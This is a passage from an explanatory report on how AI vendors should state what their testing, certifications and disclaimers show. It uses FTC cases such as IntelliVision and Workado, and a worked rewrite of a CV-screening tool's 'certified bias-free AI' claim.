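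CE marking has not guaranteed much published evidence either. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2021) found peer-reviewed evidence of effectiveness for 36 of 100 CE-marked AI products. A follow-up by Antonissen and colleagues in 2025 found it for 66 per cent of 173 products. The studies cannot show how much of this large increase came from stricter regulation and how much from hospitals asking for proof.

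The case for outside assessment is strongest where mistakes are serious and the people affected cannot detect them. A rejected job applicant, for example, normally has no way of knowing that a CV tool misread a foreign degree. By that reasoning, recruitment software is a better candidate for third-party testing than the Act's current rules suggest, once certifiers have the skills and a standard for accuracy and bias to test against. The assessor should test the product as well as audit the company, because a company's records can misstate what is in the product, as PIP's did with the silicone in its breast implants.

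Until then, the employer can require some of this in its contract, including the signed declaration of conformity, the parts of the technical file on accuracy and bias, and permission for an auditor of its choice to repeat the main tests. A vendor that has done the Annex VI assessment properly will already have the documents.

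## Stating what a document does and does not show

The CV vendor advertises its tool online as "certified bias-free AI", based on the consultancy's report, "Independent bias review: passed". Nobody has certified the tool, and no test could show that it is free of bias. The vendor's marketing staff may have written the line in good faith if they read only the report's cover.

### How organisations describe the limits of their own documents

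Statements of limits come in five common kinds, and each kind can either inform the reader or merely protect the writer. If a statement could appear unchanged in a document about a different product, the reader probably learns nothing from it about this one.

| Kind | Mostly protects the writer | Informs the reader |
|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | "Testing cannot guarantee accurate results." | "The tool rejected 45 per cent of qualified women and 30 per cent of qualified men." |
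| Limited scope | "Results may vary." | "We tested applications for office jobs only." |
| Dated result | "Correct at the time of writing." | "We tested version 3.2 in March 2026 and have not tested later versions." |
| Reliance on supplied information | "We relied on information from the client." | "The vendor chose the applications, and we did not check them against the employers' records." |
| Responsibility left to the user | "Customers are responsible for lawful use." | "Compare selection rates at your own cut-off before you reject anyone." |

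Real documents often mix the two. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation publishes a toolkit that companies can use to test their own AI systems. Its *AI Verify Primer* (2023) describes the toolkit as a way to verify "claimed performance" by self-assessment or independent assessment, so an AI Verify report may involve no outside assessor. The toolkit's public code page adds that AI Verify sets no ethical standards and does not guarantee that a tested system is safe or free of bias. The disclaimer about safety and bias could apply to any test, but the one about standards is more useful because readers then know not to look for a pass mark set by Singapore.

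A vendor that says it tested its chatbot "with AI Verify" should also name the version. In 2023 the toolkit supported only models trained on labelled examples, unless someone extended it. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, the framework has covered generative AI since an update on 29 May 2025.

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* reserves the term "AI Verify Report" for unmodified reports that the toolkit has generated under the framework. A company that deletes a poor result therefore cannot use the name, but it can withhold the whole report. The foundation promotes the framework with the slogan "Show Your AI Is Responsible, Safe, and Aligned with Global Standards". This goes beyond what the toolkit's own statement of limits allows, and more people will read the slogan than the statement.

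*About The AI RMF* (2025), published by the US standards institute NIST, describes the institute's AI Risk Management Framework as "voluntary", which is the framework's main limit. Because it is voluntary, NIST certifies no organisation or product against it, according to Modulos, a company that sells AI governance software. Anyone who advertises a "NIST AI RMF certification" is referring to a private training certificate.

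New York's published bias-audit summaries must state some limits, such as the number of people whose sex or ethnicity is unknown. Readers can use that figure in calculations, which they can't do with a general warning about "data limitations". EN 18286's Annex ZA specifies which legal duties the standard covers, and the better caveats in developers' system cards are similarly specific.

Cloud companies tend to leave responsibility to the user. Amazon's AI Service Cards, which describe services such as face matching, recommend that customers test a service on their own content, because results depend on the customer's workflow and data. Microsoft's Transparency Notes similarly stress that performance depends on who uses a system and in what setting. The College of Policing's *Validation and verification* is stricter, saying that British police forces should test every machine-learning tool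 on their own data, however much testing it has already had.

Telling customers to test for themselves is good advice for those who can do it. A police force with years of records probably can, but a small employer with 200 applicants a year cannot measure its own impact ratio with any precision. If a vendor knows that most of its customers are that small, the advice mainly shifts the blame to them.

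A "no guarantee" statement can be useful if it also explains what the testing is for. *Pre Release Testing*, a policy from the small software company ConveYour, says that testing does not guarantee correct results but is meant to find likely errors before customers rely on a feature. Features used in employment get a more rigorous review. A customer who reads the policy knows what the company was looking for and can ask what it found.

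### How people read labels and disclaimers

Readers often assume that a document's existence means the thing it describes is good. A privacy policy, for example, may say that the company sells its users' information. But in a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 52 per cent of American internet users thought that a company that posts a privacy policy keeps all their information confidential.

People also overestimate what real approvals show. Schwartz and Woloshin surveyed 2,944 US adults for *Communicating Uncertainties About Prescription Drugs to the Public* (2011). Thirty-nine per cent believed the Food and Drug Administration approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25 per cent believed it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

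The same study gives some evidence that a good statement of limits can help. Participants chose between two cholesterol drugs, only one of which had been shown to prevent heart attacks. Some first read a short explanation of why lower cholesterol does not necessarily mean fewer heart attacks. About 71 per cent of them chose the drug with the proven benefit, compared with 59 per cent of those who had no explanation. The explanation described one specific gap in the evidence, so it is more like the entries in the right-hand column of the table above than those in the left.

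Neither study concerned AI, and professional buyers may read more carefully than the public.

### Where a certification mark may appear

Suppose the vendor obtains an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its AI management system and wants to put the certifier's logo on the tool's login page. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, requires certifiers to prevent this. Vianna's *CB Registration Marks* quotes an older edition, which bans the mark from products, from packaging that consumers see, and from any use that people could take "as denoting product conformity". The rule exists because the auditors examined the company's procedures and may never have looked at the product. It predates most online software, but a login page is part of the product, so the vendor should keep the logo off it.

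Test reports count as products for this purpose. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *SAC 02* (2026) bars laboratories from putting a management-system mark on accredited reports, citing clause 8.3.2 of ISO/IEC 17021-1. A laboratory whose quality management is certified to ISO 9001 therefore cannot print that certification mark on an accredited bias test report, where readers might think the certifier had checked the numbers.

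The rules for advertising are less strict. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *BIS Mark and Accreditation Mark* (2020) never allows a management-system mark on the product, even with an explanation, but allows one on a transport box with an explanation and in pamphlets with some qualifications. The vendor could therefore use the logo in a company brochure. Printing it next to the CV tool's name would be risky, because Citation ISO Certification's *CIC Certification Representation Policy* (2023) also forbids any other use that might suggest a certified product or service.

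Bureau Veritas, another certifier, suggests a disclaimer under its mark to the effect that the maker designed and produced the product under a certified management system. The wording is accurate, but a hurried reader could still mistake it for a product certificate. The vendor could add, "The certifier did not test this tool."

Certifiers are largely responsible for enforcing these rules. They can suspend a client's certificate, but they also earn fees from that client. ISO asks people to complain first to the body that issued the certificate. It replies within 14 days to complaints it receives, but does not promise to resolve them. Certifiers can also break their own promises. TRUSTe sold websites a privacy seal that looked the same to visitors whether or not it had done the annual checks it advertised. In 2014 it agreed to pay $200,000 after US authorities alleged that it had skipped those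 checks more than 1,000 times.

An electronic mark could reduce this problem. According to iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 17030:2021* (2021), the general standard for third-party marks covers QR codes and other machine-readable codes. Unlike a copied logo, a code that links to the certifier's own record can show that a certificate has expired.

### Certified, compliant, aligned and approved

A company that uses the word "certified" is claiming that a third party reached a positive decision, so it should be able to name that party. MCAQA (2018), a UK government certification body, tells clients to identify the organisation, the type of management system and the certifier. ISO recommends the form "certified to ISO 9001:2015", which gives the year of the standard and does not suggest that ISO was involved. An AI vendor could write "Our AI management system is certified to ISO/IEC 42001:2023", followed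 by the certifier's name and the scope.

"Approved" means that someone with the power to refuse permission gave it. Having a certificate does not justify using the word. Amtivo's *Rules on claims you can make regarding certification* tells certified companies not to say that the certifier or the accreditation body UKAS has approved or endorsed them.

To call something "compliant" is to claim that it meets every applicable requirement of a named law or standard. Companies can make this claim without an outside check. It means very little when the requirements are weak, as they are in New York's bias-audit law.

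Saying that something is "aligned with" a framework commits the speaker to very little. The RAI Institute says its private certification programme aligns with NIST's framework and incorporates the framework's concepts. That may well be accurate, but NIST does not judge alignment, and there is no agreed minimum overlap for using the phrase. A buyer who sees it should ask for a table that matches the company's practices to each part of the framework and marks the parts the company does not follow.

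### IntelliVision and Workado

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that make deceptive claims, including about AI. The case closest to the CV vendor's is IntelliVision, which sold face-recognition software for home security systems. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp., Complaint*, the company's website claimed that the software had "zero gender or racial bias" and was trained on millions of faces, but the company had trained it on pictures of about 100,000 people and used technology to make variants of those pictures.

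IntelliVision had submitted its algorithms to NIST for testing in 2019, 2022 and 2023. NIST's public website showed that the algorithms' error rates differed by sex and region of birth. The algorithms were not among the 100 best on one common measure of error. The company could truthfully have advertised "tested by NIST", which would have sounded impressive without telling buyers how the algorithms performed.

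The FTC alleged that the bias claims were false, misleading or unsubstantiated when the company made them, so it did not have to prove that they were false. According to FTC guidance (2024), a seller who calls a tool accurate and bias-free needs proof when making the claim, and testing afterwards isn't enough.

Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, addressed the objection that nobody agrees on what "bias" means. He declined to define it and listed several possible meanings, such as unequal error rates or the developers' intentions. But he thought IntelliVision had to support every reasonable interpretation because it had used the word without defining it.

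His argument makes "bias-free" almost impossible to defend for a hiring tool. Buyers could reasonably take it to mean equal selection rates, equal true positive rates or equal precision, and a tool often cannot achieve all three at once. Even if a tool advanced exactly 22 per cent of 5,000 men and 22 per cent of 5,000 women in a test, the true impact ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.93 to 1.08.

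Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025) reported that IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations and that the order became final in January 2025. The order includes no fine. The FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp., Decision and Order* bars the company from making claims about accuracy or lack of bias unless it already has competent and reliable testing to support them. The order generally lasts 20 years, and the FTC put the maximum penalty at $51,744 for each violation.

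The order also lists what the company must record about its tests, and the list would suit any bias report. The company must record the dates, methods and results, the source and number of images, the number of different people in them, and any changes made to the images. It must also record anything that "calls into question or contradicts the results", the information vendors are most tempted to leave out.

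Workado's accuracy claim failed because it was too broad. The company sold a program for detecting AI-written text and claimed it was over 98 per cent accurate. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the model's developers had trained or tuned it to classify only academic writing, while customers mostly submitted marketing copy. On non-academic text written by AI, it was correct about 53 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss. The CV vendor would make the same mistake if it quoted its 87 per cent figure to a haulage company that wanted to hire drivers.

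According to the FTC, the final order from August 2025 requires Workado to have evidence for its accuracy claims, keep that evidence, and email eligible customers about the settlement. The proposed order also required the company to describe its evidence on the product's web page within a day of making a claim.

### Cases from 2026

Cox Media Group, an American broadcaster, sold small businesses a service called "Active Listening", which it said used AI and conversations overheard by smart devices to find likely customers nearby. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and that Cox was reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026) adds that Cox offered to target areas as small as a 10-mile radius, but the lists contained people from all over the country.

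The FTC (2026) finalised the orders on 27 August. Cox must pay $880,000 and two marketing firms $25,000 each, to compensate customers. Cox admitted no wrongdoing and said that its local marketing team had relied on a vendor's materials, but it still has to pay. The FTC charged the two firms with supplying those materials and with making false claims of their own. A US employer that copied "bias-free" from the CV vendor's brochure onto its careers page likewise could not count on blaming the vendor.

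Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, notes that many recent FTC cases involve claims made to businesses, which matters here because employers buy the CV tool. She counts more than a dozen cases about exaggerated AI claims in 2025. DLA Piper (2026) counted only three cases about AI-related deceptive marketing between April 2025 and early 2026, presumably using a narrower definition. On either count, the FTC will not act against most companies that exaggerate.

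Penalties can also be small in practice. In 2026, Air AI, accused of misleading small businesses about growth and earnings, accepted a ban on selling business opportunities and an $18 million judgment. According to CFO Dive, the operators will pay $50,000, about 0.3 per cent of the judgment, because the defendants could not pay the full amount.

The FTC has narrowed its approach as well. Krawiec, in *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence*, reports that in December 2025 the FTC set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, partly because it considered the order unduly burdensome. Holland & Knight (2026) describe a "dual approach", in which the agency does less about what AI products can do but still pursues false statements about them. A vendor that honestly publishes a poor impact ratio is therefore unlikely to face this kind of enforcement,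 although discrimination law still applies.

The invented employer is in the EU, where different rules apply. EU law bans misleading advertising to businesses. For sales to consumers, it also lists two practices as always unfair: displaying a quality mark without authorisation, and falsely claiming that a public or private body has approved a product.

### Rewriting "certified bias-free AI"

To replace its slogan, the vendor can answer the five questions about object, requirement, assessor, decision and duration, then add what nobody tested. Suppose the consultancy tested 3,000 archived applications. The vendor could write:

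> In March 2026 a consultancy that we hired and directed tested version 3.2 of our CV tool on 3,000 past applications for office jobs. At our standard cut-off, the tool advanced 22 per cent of 1,800 men and 20 per cent of 1,200 women, an impact ratio of 0.91. The consultancy set its own pass mark of 0.8. One customer, using a different cut-off, measured 0.76 among its own applicants. Nobody has tested the tool for bias by ethnicity, age or disability, or for other kinds of job. These results do not cover later versions. Nobody has certified or approved the tool, and we have not declared that it conforms to any standard.

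The sentence about the customer is the hardest to write and the most valuable. Without it, a buyer would expect a ratio of about 0.9, even though every remaining sentence would be true. Giving the number of men and women also lets the buyer calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval, which runs from 0.79 to 1.05, so even the good result does not quite rule out a ratio below the consultancy's pass mark.

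A marketing department won't put the full statement in a headline, but it could write "Tested for differences between men and women: read the results" and link to the statement. This headline is accurate even for someone who never follows the link, because it doesn't imply a particular result.

The vendor can check its other claims the same way.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the vendor has |
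|---|---|---|
| "Bias-free" | No test would be enough | A test by sex only |
| "Tested for bias" | Version, date, groups, data and all results, including bad ones | Enough, if it includes the 0.76 |
| "87% accurate" | A definition of "accurate", test data like the buyer's, and a baseline | Agreement with recruiters, with no baseline |
| "Certified to ISO/IEC 42001:2023" | A current certificate whose scope includes the tool's development | Nothing yet |
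| "Complies with the EU AI Act" | Complete technical documentation and a signed declaration of conformity | Part of the documentation |
| "Aligned with NIST's framework" | A comparison with each part of the framework, including gaps | Nothing |
| "Approved" | The name of the authority, the permitted use and any conditions | One customer's internal permission |

The vendor may object that it will lose sales by being honest, because a rival will keep advertising "bias-free AI" and most buyers will not ask how the rival knows. This is a fair complaint, and the FTC brings too few cases to remove the rival's advantage, but buyers can do more. If the employer sends every bidder the same form, with spaces for the version, the number of people in each group, the worst result any customer has reported and the groups nobody tested, a rival with no evidence for its claim will have to leave most of it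 blank.
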